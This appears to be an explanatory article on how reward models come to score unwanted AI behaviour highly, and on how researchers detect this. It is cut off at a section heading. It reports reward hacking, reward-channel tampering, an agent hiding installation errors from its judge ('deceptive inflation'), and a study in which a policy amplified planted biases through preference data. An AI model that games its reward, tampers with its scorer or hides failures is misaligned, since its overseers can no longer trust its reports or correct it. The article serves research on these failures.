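# False positives in reward models: how they arise and how they are found

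## What reward models do, and what counts as a false positive

A reward model is a learned function that scores the behaviour of an AI system in place of a human judge. Developers use one when they can recognise good behaviour but cannot write a formula for it, and when nobody has time to check every output. People judge a limited sample of behaviour, and a neural network learns to predict their judgements. Developers then train a second system, the *policy*, to get high predicted scores. Chat assistants learn to be helpful this way, and researchers now fine-tune robot arms with reward models that score camera images of the robot at work.

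All of this depends on the reward model's predictions staying accurate for whatever the policy ends up doing. A *false positive* is unwanted behaviour that the reward model scores as if it were wanted. Researchers have defined this precisely in more than one way, and the same response can be a false positive under one definition and acceptable under another.

### From comparisons to a score

The standard method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) divides it into three stages: the policy imitates human-written demonstrations, a reward model learns from people's comparisons between responses, and the policy then trains against the reward model. The second stage uses comparisons because people often find it much easier to pick the better of two answers than to write an ideal one. The paper's running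 example comes from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on chatbots. A user asked who the president of South Africa was. One system replied "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions change, so the user should check a current source. The user preferred the second reply.

To build the reward model, engineers often take a pretrained language model, remove its output layer, and put in a layer that returns a single number, r. They fit r with the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired contests that Zermelo introduced in 1929 and Bradley and Terry proposed independently in 1952, as *Bayesian Bradley-Terry Framework for Ranking Multi-Indicator Entities* (2026) recounts:

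P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

If two responses have equal scores, people should prefer each one half the time. With a gap of 1, they should prefer the higher-scoring response about 73% of the time, and with a gap of 3, about 95%. Training adjusts the network to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible. The correction is large when the network scores a pair in the wrong order, and close to zero when the preferred response already scores much higher.

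Developers then use the fitted score in one of two ways. *Best-of-N* leaves the policy alone: draw N responses to a prompt, score them all, keep the highest. Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself, by making high-scoring responses more probable. Since the score is only an estimate, developers usually hold the policy near its starting point with a *KL penalty*, and maximise

mean reward − β × KL(policy ‖ starting policy)

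The KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another, and β sets how heavily that movement is penalised. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper that presented OpenAI's InstructGPT, applies this penalty at every token to limit overoptimisation of the reward model. Under this objective, the best policy gives each response a probability proportional to its old probability times e^(r/β), so a small β means strong optimisation.

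Some reward models do something other than compare texts. A *state classifier* sorts each step of an agent's behaviour into classes and gives a fixed reward for each class. The one in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) uses the classes good, neutral and unsafe. A *process reward model* scores each step of reasoning instead of the final answer alone. A *generative reward model* is a language model that writes a verdict, which a program turns into a number. *Visual reward models* score images or video against an instruction; the models in *RoboReward* (2026) rate a robot's progress from 1 to 5. A *verifier* returns pass or fail, for instance by running unit tests on code. Many verifiers are ordinary programs with no learned parts, but they have the same role in training as reward models. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi,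 2026) surveys 58 studies of verifier errors.

### Three definitions

A false positive can only be defined against the *true reward*, the score that the intended judgement would give. Experimenters rarely have the true reward, so they use a stand-in, such as a simulator's record of where the objects ended up, a stricter set of tests, or a careful human reader. The stand-in's own errors can be large. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), a policy collected reward for 2,821 programs that passed a weak test suite and failed a stronger one. An audit confirmed only 1,342 of them, about 48%, as wrong code (interval 36% to 61%), so counting every program that failed the stronger suite as a false positive would have given a total about twice too high. The other failures came from a defective test in the stronger suite, an input that broke the task's own rules, or a timeout.

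Under the *threshold definition*, which suits any system that sorts behaviour into classes, a false positive is an unwanted behaviour that the reward model classes as good. Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, writes this as A(c) = 1 and T(c) = 0, where A(c) is 1 if the verifier accepts completion c, and T(c) is 1 if c is correct. The false-positive rate is then the share of incorrect completions that the verifier accepts. Reddy and colleagues use the share of neutral or unsafe states that their classifier labels as good. When the score is graded, the number of false positives depends on the chosen cut-off. *VLAW* (2026), a robotics paper, first used a vision-language model's yes-or-no answers to judge whether the robot had succeeded, which produced too many false successes. Requiring a probability above 0.8 for "yes" removed a substantial part of them but made the labeller more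 conservative.

Under the *ranking definition*, an unwanted response is a false positive if it scores higher than a wanted response to the same prompt, so that r(bad) > r(good) even though the true reward ranks them the other way. This definition needs no cut-off. It fits Bradley-Terry training, which uses only the difference between scores within a prompt, and best-of-N, which uses only their order.

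The *reference definition* fixes one side of that comparison. For each prompt, the experimenter picks an answer they trust, and an unwanted response counts as a false positive if it scores higher than that answer. The resulting rate is easy to compute and to compare between reward models, but it depends on the quality of the reference answers, since a dull or careless one is easy to outscore. Someone also has to judge that the response was unwanted, because a response that is better than the reference should score higher.

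For Bradley-Terry models, the threshold definition has a problem that changing the cut-off can't fix. *Poolwise* (2026) proves that adding any constant c(x) to the scores of all responses to a prompt x leaves the training loss, the accuracy on pairs and the ranking unchanged, because every difference r(A) − r(B) within that prompt stays the same. Suppose a good and a bad answer score 2 and −1 on one prompt, and 9 and 6 on another. A threshold of 4 rejects both answers to the first prompt and passes both answers to the second, though the reward model separates good from bad equally well in each case. Subtracting 7 from both scores on the second prompt would fit the training comparisons equally well.

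Shifting all of a prompt's scores by the same amount does not affect optimisation either. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) puts reward functions that differ only by a function of the prompt into one equivalence class, and *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment* (2023) restates its lemma that all members of a class lead to the same best policy under a KL penalty. InstructGPT's developers set a zero point by shifting the scores so that human demonstrations averaged 0, but that is one constant for the whole reward model, and the offset can still vary from prompt to prompt. In practice, the offsets will not be random in a network that shares its weights across prompts, so a threshold may carry some information, but the comparison data do not guarantee any. *ResponseRank* (2025) makes the related point that scores are comparable only between items or features that similar training comparisons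 connect.

The threshold definition suits reward models trained on absolute ratings better than it suits Bradley-Terry models, because a regression loss penalises a wrong offset. It also works for verifiers and classifiers. For a Bradley-Terry score, the ranking and reference definitions are the right ones.

### Partial reward

Optimisation can make a wrong behaviour more common even when the reward model scores it below success. Suppose a policy succeeds 20% of the time, does one particular wrong thing 10% of the time, and otherwise achieves nothing. The reward model gives 1.0 for success, 0.8 for the wrong thing and 0 for nothing. It correctly ranks the wrong thing below success, and a threshold of 0.9 would reject it. Optimising with β = 0.5 multiplies each probability by e^(r/β) and rescales, which gives 55% success, 26% nothing, and 18.5% of the wrong thing, nearly double its original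 rate.

The wrong thing becomes more frequent because it competes mostly with doing nothing, which earns a much lower reward. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) states the general rule that, under weak optimisation, an outcome becomes more frequent exactly when its mean reward exceeds that of the outcomes it competes with. Under stronger optimisation, at β = 0.1 in the same example, success takes 94% and the wrong thing falls back to 6%. This depends on the reward model scoring success clearly above a plausible failure, which many reward models do not do.

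Partial reward for the wrong thing can be a false positive, depending on whether the intended judgement would also give partial credit. A half-finished proof, for example, deserves more than a blank page. But if the wrong thing is worth no more than doing nothing under the true reward, the 0.8 is unearned, and calling it a false positive seems right even though success scores higher.

### From single errors to regions

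A single mis-scored response does little harm on its own. The harm comes from groups of similar ones. Ray built a mathematics verifier that takes the first number in a response as the answer, so it accepts every wrong response in which the correct number appears first. He calls such a group a false-positive region and stresses that its members are recognisable, unlike scattered label errors.

A *spurious reward region* is a set of behaviours that share a feature and are all false positives because of it. We can test whether the feature is responsible by changing it, keeping everything else as nearly as possible the same, and seeing whether the score changes. Two responses that differ in this way form a *counterfactual pair*. A region's *size* is the probability that the policy produces a behaviour in it. Its *excess reward* is how much higher its members score than other behaviours with the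 same true reward.

Gupta and Joshi describe controlled arithmetic experiments in which a verifier wrongly accepted any response containing a chosen trigger. The damage to the policy's accuracy roughly tracked the trigger's initial frequency multiplied by the advantage it conferred. When a trigger earned false reward only half the time, the advantage was too small and the policy never adopted it.

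The size of a false-positive region can be measured without reference to a policy. *Reward Under Attack* (2026) does this for process reward models by computing the volume under the reward surface around token sequences found by an optimiser. For one reward model the volume was 1.49, compared with 0.69 around random tokens. But the reward model with the largest volume, 1.57, was one where the found sequences brought no benefit on new problems. Volume doesn't measure how likely a policy is to reach the region. Measuring size under the policy's own distribution does, though the size then changes as the policy trains. For the same reason, rates from hand-made test sets need careful interpretation. Ray's loose verifier accepted 83% of the incorrect answers in a collection he had generated to provoke false positives. This shows that the region exists, but it is little evidence of how often an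 ordinary policy would reach it.

### Hacking, noise, false negatives and tampering

A false positive involves a scorer and a behaviour, whereas *reward hacking* also involves a policy that gains reward through that behaviour. A reward model can therefore have false positives for years without any policy reaching them.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) gave what they describe as the first formal definition of reward hacking in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They call a proxy reward and a true reward *hackable* if the two rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and each clean room adds 1 to the true reward. If the proxy counts only the attic, cleaning the attic alone scores higher on the proxy than cleaning the other two rooms (1 against 0) but lower on the true reward (1 against 2), so the two rewards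 are hackable. If the proxy counts the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen, no such reversal exists.

A ranking false positive always produces a hackable pair, made up of a policy that always gives the bad response and one that always gives the good response. A hackable pair can also exist when the proxy ranks every behaviour correctly, because the spacing of the scores matters as well as their order, for the same reason that partial reward does. Suppose three behaviours have true rewards of 0, 1 and 10 and proxy scores of 0, 9 and 10. Always choosing the middle behaviour earns a proxy score of 9 and a true reward of 1, while a coin toss between the other two averages 5 on both.

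Skalse and colleagues prove that this definition makes safety from hacking very hard to obtain. When all policies that may randomise are considered, a pair of rewards is unhackable only if both rank every policy the same way or one of them is constant. Non-trivial unhackable pairs do exist for a finite set of policies, provided that the policies' visit counts do not all lie on one line, a condition that *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds in a correction. The definition is deliberately strict, because a pair counts as hackable if optimisation *could* go wrong along any path. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) instead defines hacking as an actual loss, in which a policy trained on the proxy ends with less true reward than the base policy it started from.

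Gupta and Joshi call an error random when, given the true reward, it does not depend on the prompt or the response, and systematic when it depends on some property of the response. A policy can learn to produce that property, so it can exploit systematic errors but not random ones. In one experiment they review, a model trained with the rewards for 40% of questions flipped still reached 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark, against 75.9% with clean rewards. In another, a verifier that accepted any response containing the word "python" reduced accuracy from 85.6% to 0.6%. Random errors can also ruin training, and a different model collapsed when the experimenters flipped 30% of its rewards. The error rate alone is therefore a poor guide to how much the errors will harm training, and *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), a study of systematic errors in verifiers, concludes that researchers should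 describe the pattern of errors as well as their aggregate rate.

Reward models that produce false positives often also produce false negatives, which are wanted behaviours scored as unwanted. In *RoboReward*, one vision-language model gave 2 out of 5 to a robot that had pulled a drawer open as instructed, and 5 out of 5 to one that was still holding a toy monkey above the towel where it was supposed to put it. The two errors tend to have different causes. *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (2026) inspected environments for command-line agents and found that false positives came from leaked answers and missing checks, while false negatives came from wrong reference answers and from tests that accepted only one particular implementation.

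False positives and false negatives also have different effects. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) shows this for best-of-N with a pass-or-fail reward model. Suppose a share p of the policy's responses are correct, and the reward model's only error is to pass a share α of the incorrect ones. As N grows, the chance of selecting a correct response approaches p / (p + (1 − p)α) but never exceeds it. With p = 0.2 and α = 0.1, that limit is 71%. False negatives alone impose no such limit, because drawing more responses eventually produces a correct one that passes.

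*Tampering* means that the policy alters the scorer, or what reaches the scorer, instead of finding behaviour that an intact scorer gets wrong. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) treats tampering and scoring errors under one formalism, in which a corruption function turns each state's true reward into the reward that the agent observes. Its examples include a boat-racing agent that circled a lagoon hitting the same targets and lost every race, a house robot that finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, and an agent that hijacks the reward channel. The boat's reward program ran as written, so its circling is a false positive, whereas the hijacker tampers. The shower robot lies somewhere between the two. Skalse and colleagues concede that the boundary is imprecise, since a reward function could in principle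 penalise tampering whenever the effects show up in the state it scores. The distinction matters for repair because better training data can correct a mis-scored response but will not stop an agent that can overwrite its test file.

Everitt and colleagues also prove that if nothing limits what the corruption may look like, no agent can reduce its worst-case regret, the true reward it forgoes, below half of the worst possible. The observed rewards alone cannot reveal which of them are false, so any search for false positives needs some knowledge from outside the channel, which the trusted stand-in is meant to supply.

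### Four cases

The Ramaphosa reply was longer than the Zuma reply, but it was also correct, so rewarding it is not an error. A reward model that favours long answers because they tend to contain more is not yet producing false positives. To test whether it rewards length itself, one has to hold the content fixed. *One Bias After Another* (2026) does this with mathematics questions, using a model to expand correct answers to an average of 477 words while keeping them correct. The paper's standard is only that length should not affect the reward when correctness is the same, so that verbosity alone never lifts a wrong answer above a right one. A padded wrong answer that beats a short right one is a false positive by ranking. A reward model can also overcorrect and mark down a long correct answer, which is a false negative.

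Suppose the correct answer to a problem is 12,000. A reward model ranks correctly if it scores a sound derivation that slips to 12,001 above a page of nonsense. If best-of-N then returns 12,001 because no sampled response was correct, the fault lies with the policy. But when the scorer has to pass or fail each answer, passing 12,001 is a false positive by threshold. Gupta and Joshi report a mathematics checker that would make this error, because it accepts answers off by one whenever the reference is 10,000 or larger.

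Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, searched for strings of fragments and mixed-language tokens that a leading reward model would score highly. Two versions of the search reached mean scores of +33.64 and +43.78, while GPT-5's answers to the same prompts averaged +17.48. Using the same prompts cancels any per-prompt constants, so this comparison is sound, whereas a score above 30 would not be enough by itself. The gibberish outscored the GPT-5 answer to the same prompt in 97.6% and 100% of cases, respectively. Random tokens averaged −3.42, so the reward model does not simply reward strangeness. These strings are false positives by ranking and by reference, with a very large excess reward. An ordinary chat policy must have a near-zero probability of producing them, and the search ran without a KL penalty, so the result shows that the errors exist but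 not whether normal training would find them.

Some false positives reward the right motion on the wrong object. In an example from *TrustRoboReward* (2026), the instruction was to put an onion in a pot, and the robot put an egg there. The correct score was 1 out of 5, but four reward models gave 4, 5, 5 and 5, which are clear false positives under the threshold definition. Luo and colleagues' drawer task is less clear. Their reward model averaged 0.64 for opening the requested drawer, 0.61 for opening a different one, and 0.32 over everything the policy did, so the ranking is correct on average. An engineer might defend some credit for a competent grasp and pull early in training. But the person who asked for the middle drawer gains nothing from an open upper one, so the credit is unearned, and by the rule for partial reward it is enough to make the mistake more common. Because the robot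 also learns to open the right drawer more often, this would not count as reward hacking under the *Correlated Proxies* definition with task success as the true reward.

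## How false positives arise

A reward model learns from which responses people chose, but its training loss contains nothing about their reasons. Any feature that helps predict the choice gains weight, even if it doesn't make a response better. Some false positives come from such features. Others come from judges' mistakes, behaviour that the training data never covered, or the policy's own influence on the data. These causes often occur together, and the most obvious remedy, collecting more comparisons of the same kind, does not affect them all in the same way.

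### Spurious features in preference data

Suppose people compare answers to factual questions. When two answers are equally correct, the one that is longer by one unit (say, 100 words) wins 70% of the time. When two answers are equally long, the correct one beats the incorrect one 90% of the time. The Bradley-Terry formula turns each percentage into a gap between scores:

- one extra unit of length: ln(0.7 / 0.3) = 0.85
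- correctness: ln(0.9 / 0.1) = ln 9 = 2.20

A reward model with these two gaps reproduces the judges' choices well, and it correctly scores a right answer above a wrong one that is one unit longer. But if the network extends the length effect linearly, three extra units are worth 2.54. A wrong answer three units longer than the right one then scores 0.34 higher, and the reward model predicts that people would prefer it about 59% of the time.

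The judges may never have made such a choice. The answers in each training pair may have differed in length by at most one unit, and people's liking for length probably levels off or reverses well before three units. The reward model creates the false positive by extrapolating the preference for length linearly, and this starts to matter once a policy can write answers more than about 2.6 units longer than the right one.

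A weight of 0.85 on length can also arise when the judges do not care about length. Suppose they always pick the correct answer, and the correct answer is a unit longer in 70% of pairs and a unit shorter in the rest. A network that cannot tell correct from incorrect does best by giving length a weight of 0.85. As it gets better at recognising correctness, length helps less in predicting the judges' choices. So a spurious feature tends to gain most weight where the real quality is hard to learn. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) cites an analysis that traces reliance on spurious features to both routes, called mean spurious bias and core–spurious correlation. The "core" features are the ones that make a response good.

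Real preference data are skewed in the way this mechanism requires. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) collects published evidence that longer responses are over-represented among preferred ones, and that RLHF greatly amplifies even a slight skew. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that stylistic features were also unevenly split between the responses people chose and those they rejected in the training data of widely used reward models.

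*SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2024) introduced the terms *target features*, for the values that developers mean to teach, and *spoiler features*, for confounding ones that the reward model picks up by accident. The team studied hh-rlhf, a public Anthropic dataset of 160,800 pairs of dialogues about helpfulness and harmlessness. They compared two reward models from the open-source project OpenAssistant, one trained on hh-rlhf and an earlier one that was not. GPT-4 Turbo labelled every dialogue for 19 features, two targets and 17 spoilers. A regression estimated how many points of reward were associated with each feature, with the prompt and the other features held fixed.

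Training on hh-rlhf raised the estimate for harmlessness from −0.85 to 2.09, as the developers would have wanted. The estimate for eloquence, a spoiler, fell from 1.40 to 0.81 but remained positive. A regression can't show that eloquence itself caused the higher scores, so Revel and colleagues had another language model rewrite 1% of the pairs in a different tone and analysed those whose helpfulness and harmlessness labels stayed the same. Tone had a modest effect on the scores. The reward model agreed with the human choice on 71% of the rewritten pairs, compared with 74% for the whole dataset. When the rewrite made the preferred dialogue sound less positive, the odds that a correctly ordered pair became misordered rose by 13%.

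In the same study, the trained reward model gave the higher score to the dialogue that the human had rejected in 26% of the pairs in hh-rlhf. This figure covers the whole dataset, although the abstract words it as though it applied only where a language-model labeller disagreed with the human. In 18% of pairs both reward models had the order wrong, and in the other 8% the earlier model had it right and the later one reversed it.

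Some of the human labels were probably wrong or arbitrary, so this figure is not a false-positive rate. GPT-4 Turbo found no difference in helpfulness or harmlessness in 73% of the pairs. Where it found one, it agreed with the human label in 86% of the pairs that both reward models had ordered correctly, but in only 34% of those that both had misordered. The reward models were also small, at 435 million parameters, and the figure is now mostly of historical interest.

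More comparisons of the same kind would help with only part of this problem. If length stands in for a quality that the network could learn to recognise, more examples of that quality will reduce its reliance on length. If the judges like length, a larger sample only gives a more precise estimate of the 0.85. If all the pairs still differ by at most one unit, the network must extrapolate the value of three units, even with a very large sample.

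### Judges who are mistaken

A reward model can predict its judges' feedback perfectly and still produce false positives, because the judges may be wrong about what happened. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) recounts an early experiment in which a simulated robot hand sat in front of a ball without holding it. From the viewer's angle this looked like a grasp, and people gave it positive feedback.

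Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out what RLHF learns from people who see only part of what happened. In their model, a sequence of events s has a true return G(s), which is the total true reward it earns. The judge sees only an observation o of those events, such as a log file, and forms a belief B(s′ | o) about which sequence s′ lies behind it. The judge then values the sequence at its expected return under that belief:

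G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | o) × G(s′), summed over every possible s′

The *overestimation error* is the amount by which the events look better than they were:

E⁺(s) = max(0, G_obs(s) − G(s))

If the judge's choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula with G_obs in place of G, a reward model fitted to them will learn G_obs, up to a constant. Every sequence with a large overestimation error is then a candidate false positive.

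In one example, an agent installs a graphics driver and may then try to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for general computing on graphics cards. The judge sees only the log. Installing the driver adds 1 to the reward, a working CUDA installation adds 10, and a failed one subtracts 5. The agent can also run the CUDA installation with error messages switched off. Hiding a failure this way subtracts a further penalty, which we can set at 1.

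| What happened | What the log contains | True return |
|---|---|---|
| Driver installed, CUDA installed | both successes | 11 |
| Driver installed, agent stopped | driver success only | 1 |
| Driver installed, CUDA failed visibly | driver success and an error | −4 |
| Driver installed, CUDA failed, error hidden | driver success only | −5 |

An agent that stops early leaves the same log as one that hides a failure. Suppose stopping early is worth 1, a hidden failure is worth −5, and a judge who reads such a log thinks there is a 20% chance that it conceals a failure. The judge values the log at 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−5) = −0.2. This overestimates the hidden failure by 4.8 and ranks it above a visible failure, which gets −4, although the hidden failure is truly worse. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent switched error messages off, so switching them off never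 lowers the learned reward, and the trained policy always does it.

This would change only if the judge's suspicion exceeded 5/6, or 83%. Lang and colleagues found the same threshold when they trained reward models and policies on a simulated judge's choices.

A more suspicious judge can produce false negatives, which also make the agent behave worse. Suppose CUDA installs successfully only 10% of the time. The agent should then stop after the driver, for a return of 1, since trying openly earns −2.5 on average. A judge who is 90% sure that a short log hides a failure values stopping at −4.4, which is a false negative, so RLHF teaches the agent to openly attempt an installation that will probably fail.

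Lang and colleagues describe two patterns. In *deceptive inflation*, a policy gains apparent reward by increasing the judge's overestimation. In *overjustification*, it gives up true reward to correct an underestimate. They prove that if the observation depends only on the events, at least one of these patterns must appear whenever RLHF selects a truly suboptimal policy over an optimal one. "Deceptive" here describes an effect on the judge's beliefs, whether or not the policy intends it.

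The model of the judge is simplified. Lang and colleagues acknowledge that real people do not compute expected returns over complete sequences of events. But the basic problem requires only that two behaviours of different value look alike to the person judging them. *RLHS* (2025) argues that it also extends to judges who can see everything but have to guess at consequences, such as someone who rates travel advice before making the trip.

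More comparisons from the same judges would not correct the error. The result already assumes an unlimited number of them, and a judge who systematically mistakes a hidden failure for an early stop gives the same wrong answer every time. A larger sample would help if the errors were random slips, such as occasionally pressing the wrong button, because the better response would still win more often than not. Testing the reward model on new comparisons from the same judges would not expose the error either, because the model would predict the judges' answers correctly.

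Knowing exactly what the judge believes is not always enough to repair the reward. In the CUDA example, success produces the same log with or without hidden error messages, so we can't use comparisons to find out whether the judge would value the two cases equally. We can learn only an average of the two values unless the judge sees more of what happened.

### Behaviour that the data do not cover

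False positives can arise even when every label is correct. Many different scoring functions can fit a reward model's training examples equally well but disagree on behaviour unlike those examples. This is called *underspecification*. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) demonstrated it with BERT, a language model of 340 million parameters. The experiments repeated the same training procedure and changed only the random seed, which sets details such as the network's starting weights. The resulting predictors varied substantially in how much they relied on particular shortcuts, including stereotypes.

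Reward models vary in the same way. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) compared 25 of them and found that they performed about equally well on data like their training data but diverged on other data. Their rankings agreed less when the underlying language models had started from different seeds. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) trained ten scoring layers on the same preference data, all on top of a single frozen language model. The gap between the scores of the preferred and rejected responses still varied substantially among the ten. Per-prompt offsets can't explain this variation, although a difference in scale could explain part of it.

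When two reward models rank the same two responses in opposite orders, at least one model is wrong, unless the responses are equally good. Agreement is weaker evidence that both are right, because models that share a starting point or a dataset can also share an error.

Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, found a clear case in a simple grid world. An agent moved around an 11-by-11 image towards a goal block, which appeared in either the top left or the bottom right corner. The agent earned a reward of 1 for reaching and covering the block and 0 otherwise. The team trained a reward model on an expert agent's movements and the true rewards for them, so the training data contained no errors from human judges.

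The reward model took two images as input, one from before each move and one from after. The correct rule needs both, because the agent hides the goal block when it lands on the block, and only the earlier image shows where the block was. Michaud and colleagues measured how sensitive the score was to each pixel and found that the score depended almost entirely on the later image. They guessed that the network had learned a different rule, which gives 0 if a goal block is visible and 1 if none is. During training, the goal disappeared from view only when the agent covered it, so both rules gave the same answers.

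They then built transitions by hand to tell the two rules apart. The reward model gave close to 1 when the goal block was removed, where the true reward was 0. It gave close to 0 when there were two goal blocks and the agent landed on one of them, where the true reward was 1. It gave a large negative number when there were many goal blocks. The same wrong rule produced the false positive in the first case and the false negative in the second.

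These errors did not necessarily harm a policy. In a new environment with two goals, the reward model gave about 0 for reaching a goal and slightly less than 0 everywhere else. This still ranked reaching a goal highest, and policies trained on it did almost as well as policies trained on the true reward. To show how the rule could fail, Michaud and colleagues imagined, but did not build, an environment with an object that removes every goal block when the agent touches it. The learned reward would lead the agent to that object, and the agent would earn nothing under the true reward.

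A similar shortcut appeared in the Atari game Seaquest, where the reward model relied mainly on the score display, which changes as soon as the player scores. In Breakout, another Atari game, the display updates one step too late to be useful, and the reward model relied on the position of the ball instead. Hiding the display in Seaquest made the learned reward much noisier. A policy trained on it still earned 540 points, compared with 712 when the display was visible. Policies trained on the true reward also did worse without the display, falling from 1,746 to 934, so the drop can't be attributed to the reward model alone.

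The three-unit answer in the length example is another example of a gap in coverage, as is the navigation reward model of Reddy and colleagues, which extrapolated past the goal. For language models, Liu and colleagues describe the general problem as a change of distribution. The reward model learns from one distribution of responses, but the optimised policy produces another, so accuracy on the first does not guarantee accurate scores on the second.

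A larger sample will eventually include a missing behaviour that is rare in the source of the data, but not one that never occurs there. A million more expert runs in the grid world would contain no case in which the goal vanished while the agent stood somewhere else, so someone has to construct that case, as Michaud and colleagues did.

### Data that the policy itself produces

In RLHF, people often compare responses generated by the policy, so features that tend to occur together in the policy's responses also occur together in the reward model's training data. If the policy's best responses share some irrelevant mannerism, the reward model will learn to score that mannerism highly, even when the labels are correct.

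In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) built an extreme version of this situation. They use "alignment tampering" to mean cases where the model under training influences the preference data so that RLHF reinforces unwanted behaviour. The term is broader than tampering as defined earlier, because the policy doesn't overwrite anything. The experimenters planted the unwanted behaviour themselves.

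Researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, an open language model, to respond in one of two ways when a prompt contained the phrase "can you". About half the time, it was meant to give a helpful and safe answer that kept mentioning "AI". Otherwise, it was meant to give an unhelpful or harmful answer that did not mention "AI". The researchers then sampled four responses to each of 5,120 prompts from hh-rlhf. GPT-4.1 ranked the four for helpfulness and harmlessness, and the best and worst became a training pair. "AI" appeared only in the preferred response in 41.21% of pairs, and only in the rejected response in 0.12%.

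When GPT-4.1, the judge, compared answers with similar content, it preferred the version without the keyword 79.4% of the time, so it was not biased towards the keyword. Human judges' labels were also skewed towards responses with the keyword. Twenty people picked the best and worst responses to 1,000 prompts. Among the 993 usable cases, the keyword appeared only in the best response in 36.05% and only in the worst in 1.31%. The judges mostly chose the better answers, but the labels did not record why those answers were better, and the keyword correlated almost perfectly with quality.

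Hahm and colleagues trained a reward model on the GPT-4.1 pairs and tested it on 1,000 new pairs of responses with similar content, where only one response in each pair contained the keyword. The response with the keyword scored higher in 76.9% of pairs, with a mean score of 5.84 against 5.23 for the response without it. Reinforcement learning then raised the share of responses containing the keyword from 19.4% to nearly 100%, and best-of-N raised it from 20% to 60% as N went from 1 to 16.

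The effect didn't depend on the trigger phrase. When the model mixed the two kinds of answer on all prompts, best-of-N raised the keyword's share from 45.4% to 97.2%. The same method also amplified nine biases besides the word "AI", including brand promotion, political propaganda and talk of self-preservation. The effect required the keyword responses to be better than the others. When they were only slightly better, their share rose from 11.0% to 33.2%, and when the two kinds were about equally good, it did not rise. When the researchers mixed skewed pairs into ordinary hh-rlhf data, amplification appeared once those pairs made up 5% of the total.

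Hahm and colleagues tried two obvious responses, using reward models that had never seen the skewed data and using ones designed to ignore spurious features. For the first, they used Skywork-Reward, SARM, URM and QRM, which are independent reward models that do well on a standard benchmark. For the second, they trained reward models on the skewed pairs using InfoRM, WARM and RRM, which are methods for making reward models more robust. Scores in the table are comparable only within a row.

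| Reward model | Trained on the skewed pairs | Keyword version scored higher, similar content | Mean score in best-of-N, with keyword | Mean score in best-of-N, without keyword |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | yes | 76.9% | 6.57 | −1.91 |
| InfoRM | yes | 87.0% | 4.59 | −0.65 |
| WARM | yes | 96.8% | 3.41 | −1.33 |
| RRM | yes | 62.6% | 1.33 | −3.75 |
| Skywork-Reward | no | 24.2% | −6.34 | −37.4 |
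| SARM | no | 13.8% | −0.10 | −0.19 |
| URM | no | 12.9% | 6.43 | −0.11 |
| QRM | no | 30.3% | 2.44 | 1.42 |

The four independent reward models usually gave lower scores to responses with the keyword when the content was similar, yet all four scored the keyword responses higher in best-of-N. These results are consistent because the paired test isolates the keyword, whereas best-of-N compares whatever the policy wrote, and this policy's good answers usually contained the keyword. For Skywork-Reward, the keyword lowered the score by about 4.5 points in the paired test, but the keyword responses scored about 31 points higher in best-of-N because the difference in quality far outweighed the penalty.

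The independent reward models made no systematic mistake here under the ranking definition, because a helpful answer that mentions AI too often is better than a harmful one that doesn't mention it. The policy caused the problem by generating few good answers without the keyword, as in the earlier case where best-of-N had no correct answer to choose from.

InfoRM, WARM and RRM all had false positives, and the way each works suggests why. InfoRM discards information that does not help predict people's choices, but the keyword helped a great deal in this dataset. WARM averages the weights of several reward models, but all of them were trained on the same skewed pairs, so averaging would not remove an error they shared. RRM adds pairs in which the rejected response comes from a different prompt, which should even out features unrelated to the question. This reduced the skew but did not remove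 it. The keyword still appeared only in the preferred response in 10.32% of the augmented pairs, and only in the rejected response in 4.11%. RRM had the weakest bias of the three in the paired test.

Under reinforcement learning, WARM's policy reached a keyword rate of 100% and beat the starting policy in over 90% of comparisons. The keyword rates for InfoRM and RRM peaked at 59% and 67%, but their policies reached win rates of only 64% and 70%. InfoRM and RRM limited the use of the keyword but also prevented some of the improvement in quality.

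Another experiment isolates the effect of the reward model's error. Hahm and colleagues took two models without the planted link between keyword and quality and trained them against reward models fitted to the skewed pairs. Keyword use rose from 10.0% to 21.4% in one and from 11.0% to 15.0% in the other. So the reward model's false positives were enough to spread the keyword by themselves, though it spread much less than when the policy also linked it to quality. This comparison is rough because the base models differed between the experiments.

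The original set-up was also much harsher than ordinary training is likely to be, since the experimenters had made sure that answers without the keyword were bad. Hahm and colleagues acknowledge that it is still unknown whether such links arise naturally. The results for a slight quality advantage and for 5% of the data suggest that a natural link would not need to be nearly as strong to have an effect.

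More comparisons from the same policy would repeat the same skew. Hahm and colleagues also tried collecting new comparisons from the optimised policy, over five rounds. By then almost every response contained the keyword, so most of the new pairs had it in both responses. The share of pairs with the keyword only in the preferred response fell from 41.21% to 16.88%. In the fifth round the policy adopted the keyword much more slowly, but its answers also improved more slowly. The most informative pairs would contain a good answer without the keyword and a poor one with it. Pairs with the keyword only in the rejected response made up at most 0.12% of the data in any round, so those examples would have to come from another model or from people.

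## Why rare false positives matter once a policy is optimised

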